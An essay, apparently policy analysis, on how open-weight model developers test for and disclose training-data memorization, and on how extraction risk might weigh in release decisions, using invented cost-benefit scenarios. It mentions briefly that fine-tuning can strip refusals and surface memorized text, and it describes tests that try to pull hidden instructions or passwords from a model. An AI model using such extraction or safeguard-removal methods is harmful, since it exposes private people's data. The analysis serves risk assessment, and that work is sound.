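Google tested Gemma 3 for memorization and published the results in March 2025. Its July 2026 report on Gemma 4 contains no such results. Anyone who wants to know what training data might be extracted from published weights has to rely on technical reports, model cards and announcements, which developers write mainly to show how well a model performs.

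### Google's Gemma reports

For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google ran the standard extraction test on passages from across the training data, prompting with 50 tokens and comparing the output with the next 50. It counted exact matches, and also counted a passage as approximately memorized if the output differed from the original by no more than 10 percent.

Gemma 3 memorized much less text than Google's earlier models. On average, its rate of approximate memorization was roughly 24 times its rate of exact memorization, so a developer who published only the exact rate would have left out most of the memorized text.

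Google also scanned the memorized outputs for personal information. The scanner ignores context and raises many false alarms, yet it found no personal information in the outputs of any Gemma 3 model. This is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence about typical passages than about the few people at greatest risk. Google doesn't say how many passages it tested, so readers can't work out how high the true rate could be.

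In a footnote, Google adds that it does "not state or imply" that a model contains a copy of its training data. It says a model instead "memorizes attributes" of the data, which sometimes lets the model generate the text. Eight months later, the Munich court rejected a similar argument from OpenAI.

Most published memorization rates have come from Google. Google lists seven earlier reports that include one. Six are about its own models, and the seventh is Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3.

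Google seems to have dropped the practice with Gemma 4. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google removed "certain personal information" from the training data and filtered it to reduce recitation. The report doesn't say how well either measure worked. Google's list of harmful outputs for Gemma 3 included personal details such as Social Security numbers, but the corresponding lists in the Gemma 4 report and Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, don't include them.

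Google may still have run these tests, and it gives no reason for the change. Copyright law gives developers a reason to keep such results private, because after the Munich ruling against OpenAI, future claimants in Germany may be able to use a company's published memorization rate as evidence against it.

The timing also limited the report's usefulness, because Google had published the weights on April 2, 2026, about three months earlier. Even if the report had contained a worrying memorization rate, people would already have had copies of the model.

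### OpenAI's gpt-oss model card

In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI argues that testing an open-weight model should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify it, including by fine-tuning. OpenAI applied this principle to biology and cybersecurity. It also applies to training data extraction, because fine-tuning can make a chat model output memorized text that it had stopped producing. But the model card has no section on memorization or privacy.

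Two tests in the card could be mistaken for privacy tests. One checks whether users can make the model reveal its hidden instructions or a password in them. It covers text the model receives while running, not text from its training data.

PersonQA tests models on publicly available facts about people. The larger gpt-oss model answered 29.8 percent of the questions correctly and 49.1 percent incorrectly. OpenAI counts a correct answer as a success, but in a test of private details, a correct answer could be a leak.

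The table compares the three documents. "Not reported" means only that the document gives no result.

| | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization rate | Exact and approximate | Not reported | Not reported |
| Method | 50-token prompt, 50-token continuation | Not reported | Not reported |
| Test for personal data in memorized text | Scan found none | Not reported | Not reported |
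| Attack on the weights after fine-tuning | Not reported | Not reported | Biology and cybersecurity only |
| Stated test for release | Benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks | Same as Gemma 3 | Review against "High" capability thresholds |
| Limit on memorization | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Google's test for release is broad enough to include extraction, but Google set no limit in advance, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI's thresholds are more definite, but no amount of memorized personal data would reach them.

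### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon Ergo

Mistral staged the release of its Large 4 model. According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), the company opened a preview on October 6 and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights.

Mistral kept training the model during those weeks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the extra training improved the model's coding and cyber defence scores. The weights that people downloaded therefore differed from those in the original preview. Models tend to retain text from late in training more strongly, so a developer that tests a preview for training data leaks should repeat the tests on the final weights.

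Mistral's highlighted safety result is that the released model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cybersecurity requests, compared with 94 percent for Kimi K3 and 51 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures are poor evidence about extraction, since a prompt containing the first half of a web page isn't a malicious cybersecurity request. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals.

Amazon released Ergo on December 1. The announcement compares it with models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and those from Z.AI and Mistral, mostly on coding and office work (Amazon, 2026). Some comparisons used tasks from Amazon's own businesses, and Amazon kept the data for those tasks out of training so that Ergo couldn't do well by having seen the answers.

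Google similarly removes benchmark questions from Gemma's training data. Developers therefore already guard against memorization when it could distort their performance scores. They could use similar methods to set aside real records as a control group for a privacy test.

Ai2 publishes OLMo's training data as well as its weights, so outsiders can measure memorization themselves. Few commercial developers are likely to do the same, but they could publish test results without the data. The VaultGemma and Apertus teams both reported memorization tests.

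### What safety frameworks cover

Several large developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that would require stronger safeguards or stop a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The frameworks that Google, Meta and Amazon published in 2024 and 2025 also focus on dangerous capabilities. None of the four frameworks makes training data extraction a criterion for release.

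A developer could reasonably defend leaving extraction out of the frameworks. They are for severe, large-scale harm, while a leaked phone number usually hurts one person, and data protection law already covers it. But the frameworks often provide the only published criteria for stopping a release. A developer that leaves extraction out needs another rule for deciding when a model leaks too much, and the Gemma and gpt-oss documents don't contain one.

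Extraction tests on a more capable model may not show whether a less capable one leaks training data. For Gemma 3, Google used a streamlined set of safety evaluations, partly because thoroughly testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. That reasoning makes sense for dangerous skills, but a weaker model can leak a record that a stronger one doesn't if its training data was different or contained more copies of the record.

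Google argued that Gemma 3 would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger open models were already available. That argument doesn't apply to a customer's email that appears only in Google's training data.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

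Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must also allow people to use, change and share the model freely. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows all three. Mistral planned a custom licence for Large 4, and the Hugging Face page for Amazon's Ergo also lists a custom licence, so whether these two models are exempt depends on the terms.

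The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The usual rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of weights and the number of training tokens. For the largest Gemma 3 model, this gives:

$$6\times(27\times10^{9})\times(14\times10^{12})\approx2.3\times10^{24}$$

That is less than a quarter of the threshold. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia processors for about two months. If they ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, the total would be around 2 × 10²⁵, or twice the threshold. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the largest open-weight models may not qualify for the exemption.

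The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks they find. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer could treat large-scale extraction of personal data as one of these other risks.

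The Code's copyright chapter comes closer to a rule on extraction. Signatories commit to using proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in ways that infringe copyright. For published weights, these safeguards would have to be measures such as removing duplicates from the training data or training with Goldfish loss, not output filters.

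For open-source models, signatories must also warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited. The chapter doesn't set a maximum memorization rate or require developers to publish their models' rates. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

The EU AI Act gives less protection when someone fine-tunes an existing model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model, so the cutoff would be about 700,000 hours. A hospital could fine-tune the model on all its patient records and stay far below that. The GDPR would still apply, but the hospital wouldn't have to publish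 a summary of its training content under the AI Act.

### The public summary of training content

The training-content summary applies even to open-source models. Developers use the Commission's template to name large public datasets, describe private and user data, and list the websites that supplied the most scraped text. The template does not cover what the model memorized.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemma 4 family. Its first version is dated July 31, 2026, almost four months after the release and two days before the Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers.

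AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an evaluation by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave the summary a C for transparency and a C for usefulness. The section on public datasets scored 7 percent for transparency and zero for usefulness. In the part of the template for listing large datasets, Google wrote that its data came from sectors such as education, government, law and research. AIAL also found that the summary barely differed from the one for Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro models.

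A summary this vague doesn't much help people who want to test a model for their text. A newspaper can prompt Gemma 4 with its articles whether or not the summary lists the newspaper, but someone worried about a specific dataset can't tell whether the test is worth running.

### US policy on open weights

The United States has no comparable federal requirement. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for now. It recommended collecting evidence about their risks and preparing to act if the risks grew. NTIA based its assessment on the marginal risk of open weights.

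In January 2025, the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open models and leaves developers to decide whether to publish weights.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test for extraction before publishing weights. Federal policy has mostly treated openness as a question of national security and competition with China, and neither concern has much to do with whether a model reveals a private person's phone number.

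California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Training data taken from web pages almost always does, so readers learn little from this disclosure about what people can extract from a model.

Another California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, but only for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Ordinary leaks of personal data fall outside that definition.

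### Why developers publish weights, and what critics want

Developers often cite control as a reason for openness. Amazon says customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Mistral makes a similar case to governments and companies that don't want to depend on foreign providers. Google argues more broadly that openness can spread the benefits of AI across society.

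Privacy is one of the benefits of releasing weights. OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially helpful in global health, where privacy and cost can be obstacles. A clinic that runs gpt-oss on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' questions to OpenAI. This protects the people who use the model, but not the people in its training data. Extraction threatens that second group, which may not include the clinic's patients.

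Critics object that developers claim the advantages of openness while withholding the information needed to judge the risks. The European Open Source AI Index found no datasheet for Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, and no information about its pre-training or fine-tuning data. The index entry needs checking, because it has at least one error, a model card link that leads to another company's model. If the main finding is right, people who downloaded Large 3 had little information to help them decide which personal data to test for.

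Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* encourages companies that build on the model to follow local privacy rules and use techniques that protect privacy. A company in the EU may need to know whether the weights contain personal data before it can follow that advice, and Google is in a much better position to find out.

Developers can argue that publishing detailed lists of their training data would help competitors and invite lawsuits. The concern about competitors is reasonable for a list of licensed datasets or the exact proportions of the training mixture. That concern is much weaker for a memorization rate, the number of passages tested and the results of a scan for personal data, which reveal almost nothing about how to build a rival model.

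## How much weight extraction risk should carry in the decision

A developer might learn from an audit that 200 people's home addresses can be extracted from its model. To decide whether to release the weights, the developer also needs to know whether anyone is likely to look for the addresses, what harm exposing them could cause, and what people would lose if the weights stayed private.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a widely cited six-step framework for assessing marginal risk. The analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defenses, estimates how much risk open weights add, asks how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They also say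 their framework can't settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for what is lost by not releasing a model.

### Adding up the harm

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm. It builds on the definition from the US standards agency NIST, which combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences are. For extraction, a simple illustration of the same idea is:

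$$H=\sum_k n_k\,(p_k-q_k)\,(1-a_k)\,h_k$$

H is the added harm from publishing the weights instead of offering the same model through a query service. For each kind of content k, n is the number of extractable items. The chance that someone extracts and misuses a given item is p if the weights are public and q if they aren't. The chance that this person would have found the item elsewhere is a, and h is the average harm.

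The table applies the formula to an invented model trained on web pages. All the figures are assumptions.

| Content | Items (n) | Added chance of misuse (p − q) | Not available elsewhere (1 − a) | Harm per item (h) | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details still on public pages | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.05 | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| Home addresses since deleted from the web | 200 | 0.0006 | 0.9 | $500,000 | $54,000 |
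| Working passwords and keys | 500 | 0.01 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | | | | | $105,500 |

The 200 deleted addresses account for 36 times as much harm as the 10,000 public contact details. Search engines no longer find the deleted addresses, and some people may have removed theirs because they were hiding from someone. A developer who reported only the total number of extractable items would miss this difference in harm.

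Every input is hard to estimate. The estimate of how many items are extractable has to allow for better attacks. The chance of misuse depends on the most skilled person who tries, not the typical user. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and share the result with ordinary users. Similarly, one person could extract a list of addresses and post it for anyone to search. A model that rarely reproduces its training data in ordinary use may still be dangerous for a particular person, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* warns against treating a low rate as evidence that any given document is safe.

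The total is therefore too uncertain to settle a close decision. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compared four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best under some of them. The total is more useful for finding which assumption the decision depends on, so that the developer can investigate it.

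### What to compare a release with

A developer's real alternative to publishing a model's weights is usually a query service, but many developers compare their models with competitors' models. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred to this comparison, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI argue that strict safeguards achieve little if a rival has already released a similar model without them. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

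They also note that total risk stays the same only if it doesn't grow with the number of people using unsafe models. Accidental disclosure does grow with use, since each additional user might receive a stranger's phone number.

The abstract of *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. Measured against the second, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Extraction adds a further problem, because each model that leaks the same data makes it less useful to remove the others. Suppose a rival's open model has already memorized a woman's address, and a developer's new model has memorized it too. The new release seems to add almost no risk, but if she then persuades hosting sites to remove the first model, the second will keep her address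 in circulation.

A developer should therefore discount content that is available elsewhere only if that other source is likely to last. A phone directory in a national library meets this condition, but a closed model that leaks the same content today may not, because its provider can fix or retire it next month while published weights remain available. The provider's control is incomplete, though, because attackers can keep the answers they have already collected from a service and apply a stronger attack to them later, as Brännvall and colleagues note.

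OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the fact that a release can't be undone. For gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gave comparison with existing models more weight than in earlier releases, because OpenAI could do so little once the weights were published. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls making open releases depend on comparison with earlier open releases a slippery slope. The second position is stronger for extraction, because an earlier leak doesn't justify a developer in leaking the same data again.

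Some critics reject marginal risk altogether. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second, equally careless laboratory doesn't excuse the first. A commenter replied with a case where three developers are each likely to cause the same disaster, and removing one lowers the overall chance only from about 89 to 86 percent. The calculation correctly describes how little one developer can prevent, but every developer could use the same excuse.

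Marginal risk is still the right measure for content that really is available elsewhere, provided the developer states the increase in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, "10 percent more memorization than our last model" means little unless readers know how much the last model memorized and what kind of text it was.

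Commey's model also helps distinguish personal data from hazardous knowledge. Withholding a capable AI model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about a year on average, so after two years only 15 percent of them would still lack one. A patient's confidential note has no substitute, so withholding the weights protects the patient for as long as the weights stay private.

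### When waiting is worth its cost

Developers can publish a withheld model later but can't withdraw a published one, which seems to favor waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest. An owner who clears the forest now can't get it back, while one who waits may learn that it contains something valuable and can still clear it if it doesn't. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of what the owner learns by waiting.

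For a model, a delay of T months is worth its cost if:

$$r\,d\,(L-F)>b\,T$$

Here r is the chance that the model has a serious leak nobody has found, and d is the chance that the delay will reveal it. L is the harm if the developer releases the model with the leak, F is the cost of fixing it before release, and b is the benefit people lose for each month of delay.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such a leak, a planned test would find it half the time, and catching it would save $5 million. The test is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $5 million, or $250,000. If each month without the model costs its users $50,000, the developer should be willing to wait up to five months for the result. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a leak falls to about 5 percent. A further test that would catch only one leak in fifty is then worth about $5,300, which justifies a delay of about three days.

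A developer who delays a release should be waiting for a particular piece of information, such as the result of an audit. Waiting until nobody can invent a better attack would mean waiting forever, and the OECD chapter likewise says that delay gains nothing when ignorance can't be resolved. A developer can only guard against unknown attacks by leaving a safety margin or using protection that holds for every attack.

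Delay also has a large downside because a model that is among the best when its training ends may be well behind six months later. Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This may be why long delays like GPT-2's are unusual. According to Commey, Kimi K3's weights came out eleven days after the model was announced, and those of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day each was announced. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment for safety in the documentation of 16 widely used open models or model families, though some developers may have done it without saying so.

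Staged release can reduce the drawbacks of waiting because some users get access immediately. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyzes a similar choice for companies adopting AI. A small pilot costs something, but the company learns things from it that it wouldn't learn by waiting. According to the paper, deciding in stages gives flexibility only if the decision-maker has a meaningful choice later. A developer that has already promised customers the weights on a particular date may not have that choice.

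What a developer can learn about extraction risk also depends on who has the weights. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not a development project went ahead. This is only partly true of extraction. Researchers find new attacks by studying other models, but outsiders can't try most of these attacks on a model without its weights. Giving the weights to a few trusted researchers while release is delayed solves much of this problem.

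*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory that weighs its own losses from delay against the welfare of people defending themselves, and concludes that it may not wait long enough. In the example above, a developer that bore only 5 percent of the harm would value the test at $12,500. If it also lost $50,000 for each month of delay, it would wait about a week instead of five months. Commey also describes the opposite failure, in which a company that earns money from subscriptions may withhold weights that society would be better off having. Protecting privacy would be a convenient reason to give.

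### Arguments for modest and heavy weight

Several facts support giving extraction modest weight. The average record is hard to extract, and most of what researchers have recovered from web-trained models was already public. Withholding the weights also wouldn't prevent extraction. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers extracted parts of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it, and calls it very plausible that the same method would reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorization in other leading models. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o increased the share of a book they could recover by a factor of 2.5 to more than 15.

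A query service also requires users to send their prompts to the provider, so withholding weights can protect the privacy of people described in the training data but reduce it for anyone whose information appears in a prompt.

Open weights also let outsiders check the developer's claims. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, which makes it impossible to repeat earlier experiments on them. Much of what researchers know about memorization comes from models they could download. If developers offered models only through query services, somewhat less training data might leak, but researchers might also know far less about what was leaking.

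One argument for giving extraction risk heavy weight is that the harm falls unevenly. The total loss is the same whether a thousand people each lose $50 or one person loses $50,000, but most people would consider the second outcome worse. The people harmed also had no say in the release, and the benefits go mostly to others.

The sum may also underestimate the harm from text that looks innocuous. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, argue that privacy harm can come from a chain of steps that each seem acceptable. In their example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell an insurer about the diagnosis. A chatbot that remembers an earlier conversation helps with the insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital visits and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software rates the survivor as a higher risk. The example concerns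 a chatbot's memory of its user, but memorized training data could contribute to a similar chain. A clinic's name, a job title and a date may be harmless until someone combines them, so judging each extracted item separately will miss this kind of harm.

The arguments for giving extraction risk modest weight are convincing for text that was public and still is, but weak for confidential records that aren't available through search engines and weren't used to train rival models. The weight given to extraction risk should therefore depend mainly on where the training data came from, and much less on the model's size or capability.

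### Three invented releases

The examples below, whose inputs are all invented, compare four options: publishing the weights, offering a gated download to approved users, keeping the model as a query service, and retraining it before publishing. The query service is the baseline, with a value of zero. The value of each other option is how much better or worse it is for society than the query service, counting benefits, costs and expected harm.

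**A general web-trained model.** Assume that opening the weights of the model in the first table would bring users $10 million more in benefits than the query service. A gated download would bring half the benefits and half the added harm. Retraining on cleaner data would remove nearly all the added harm, but would cost $5 million for computing and $1 million in delay.

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a public model on patient notes. Its audit extracts notes about 40 patients, and the hospital assumes that better attacks could expose 200. This allowance is reasonable because *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) recovers fine-tuning text word for word by comparing a model's output probabilities before and after fine-tuning, and anyone could download the original public model. None of the notes are available elsewhere. The chance that someone misuses an exposed patient's notes is 10 percent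 with open weights, 3 percent with a gated download to other hospitals and 1 percent with a query service for doctors. Misuse would cause an average of $50,000 in harm per patient. Open weights would bring $1 million in benefits, and a gated download would bring $800,000.

The hospital could also remove the identifying details and repeat the fine-tuning. This would cost $100,000 and make the model less accurate, which would reduce the benefits of publishing to $800,000. A new audit extracts nothing but can't rule out that ten patients remain exposed.

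A biology model is trained on genetic sequences and laboratory notes that only approved institutions may use. The main danger comes from what the model learned from this data rather than from extraction of the data itself. Experts estimate that publishing the weights would add between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is between $1 million and $100 million. Open weights would bring $20 million in benefits. A gated download would bring $10 million in benefits and a tenth of the added harm, mostly because a copy could leak. A version retrained without the restricted data would cost $4 million, bring $8 million in benefits and add no significant risk.

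| Release | Publish | Gated download | Query service | Retrain, then publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-trained model | +$9.9 million | +$4.9 million | 0 | +$4 million |
| Hospital notes | +$100,000 | +$600,000 | 0 | +$655,000 |
| Restricted biology | −$80 million to +$19 million | 0 to +$9.9 million | 0 | +$4 million |

The developer should probably release the web-trained model's weights. The added harm from release would have to be about 95 times larger to cancel the benefits, so even a much better extraction attack is unlikely to change this conclusion. The developer can also cut the added harm almost in half by asking the owners of the leaked keys to cancel them before release. Retraining the model just to remove the addresses would cost far more than the expected harm, though filtering them out before training would have cost little. Release would still carry about a one in ten chance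 that someone is seriously harmed because of a deleted address.

For the hospital, the sum slightly favors publishing the first version, even though about 18 more patients would have their notes misused. Retraining has the highest value and is fairly easy, because the hospital only has to repeat the fine-tuning. Gated download comes close in the table, but it depends on every recipient keeping the file secure.

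The biology estimates are too uncertain for the developer to use the sum to decide whether to publish the original model. The argument that similar models already exist, which helped justify releasing gpt-oss, doesn't apply to a model trained on data that other developers couldn't get. The best choice is probably to publish the retrained version and offer the original to approved researchers through a query service. Researchers would keep most of the benefits, and the developer could still withdraw the dangerous original.

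### Findings that should stop a release

The hospital's result depends heavily on the dollar value someone chose for a patient's suffering. Raising that value from $50,000 to $60,000 per patient turns the $100,000 gain from publishing the first version into an $80,000 loss. A hospital that wanted to publish could easily find reasons to prefer the lower figure. Some findings should therefore stop a release even if the calculation shows a net gain.

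Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, recommend deciding in advance what a developer will do at each level of expected harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and context. Tse and colleagues use three zones: full release in the green zone, restricted or staged release in the yellow zone, and suspension in the red zone. Their red lines cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not leaks of personal data. For training data, a short list of reasons to stop could be:

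- The model can reproduce illegal abuse images.
- Testers have extracted a confidential record about an identifiable person.
- The model reveals working passwords or keys that their owners haven't yet cancelled.
- The model gives more help with weapons than a limit set in advance, whatever rivals have released.

Each of these would block publication only until the developer had fixed the problem and retested the model. The hospital couldn't publish its first version or offer it as a gated download, because either would give the confidential notes to people outside the hospital.

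The list of leaks that rule out a release has to stay short. A rule against any extractable phone number would block almost every web-trained model, often to protect numbers that businesses already display publicly. Developers should weigh ordinary leaks of public information against the benefits of release.

An absolute bar on releasing models that reveal confidential records gives developers a reason to test less, because a company that tests ten records is less likely to find one that can be extracted than a company that tests a million. The rules therefore have to set a minimum for testing, including how many sensitive records to test and how many planted records the test must be able to find.

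Even then, people get unequal protection under the bars. Suppose the developer of the web-trained model identifies ten of the 200 people with deleted addresses and decides to treat those addresses as confidential. It would have to protect those ten people before publishing, while the other 190, who face the same danger, would count only as an estimate in the sum. The developer can't remove an address it hasn't found, but the possible harm to those 190 people is a good reason to pay for a larger search. Because the developer pays for that search and gains from an early release, someone else should decide how large it has to be.
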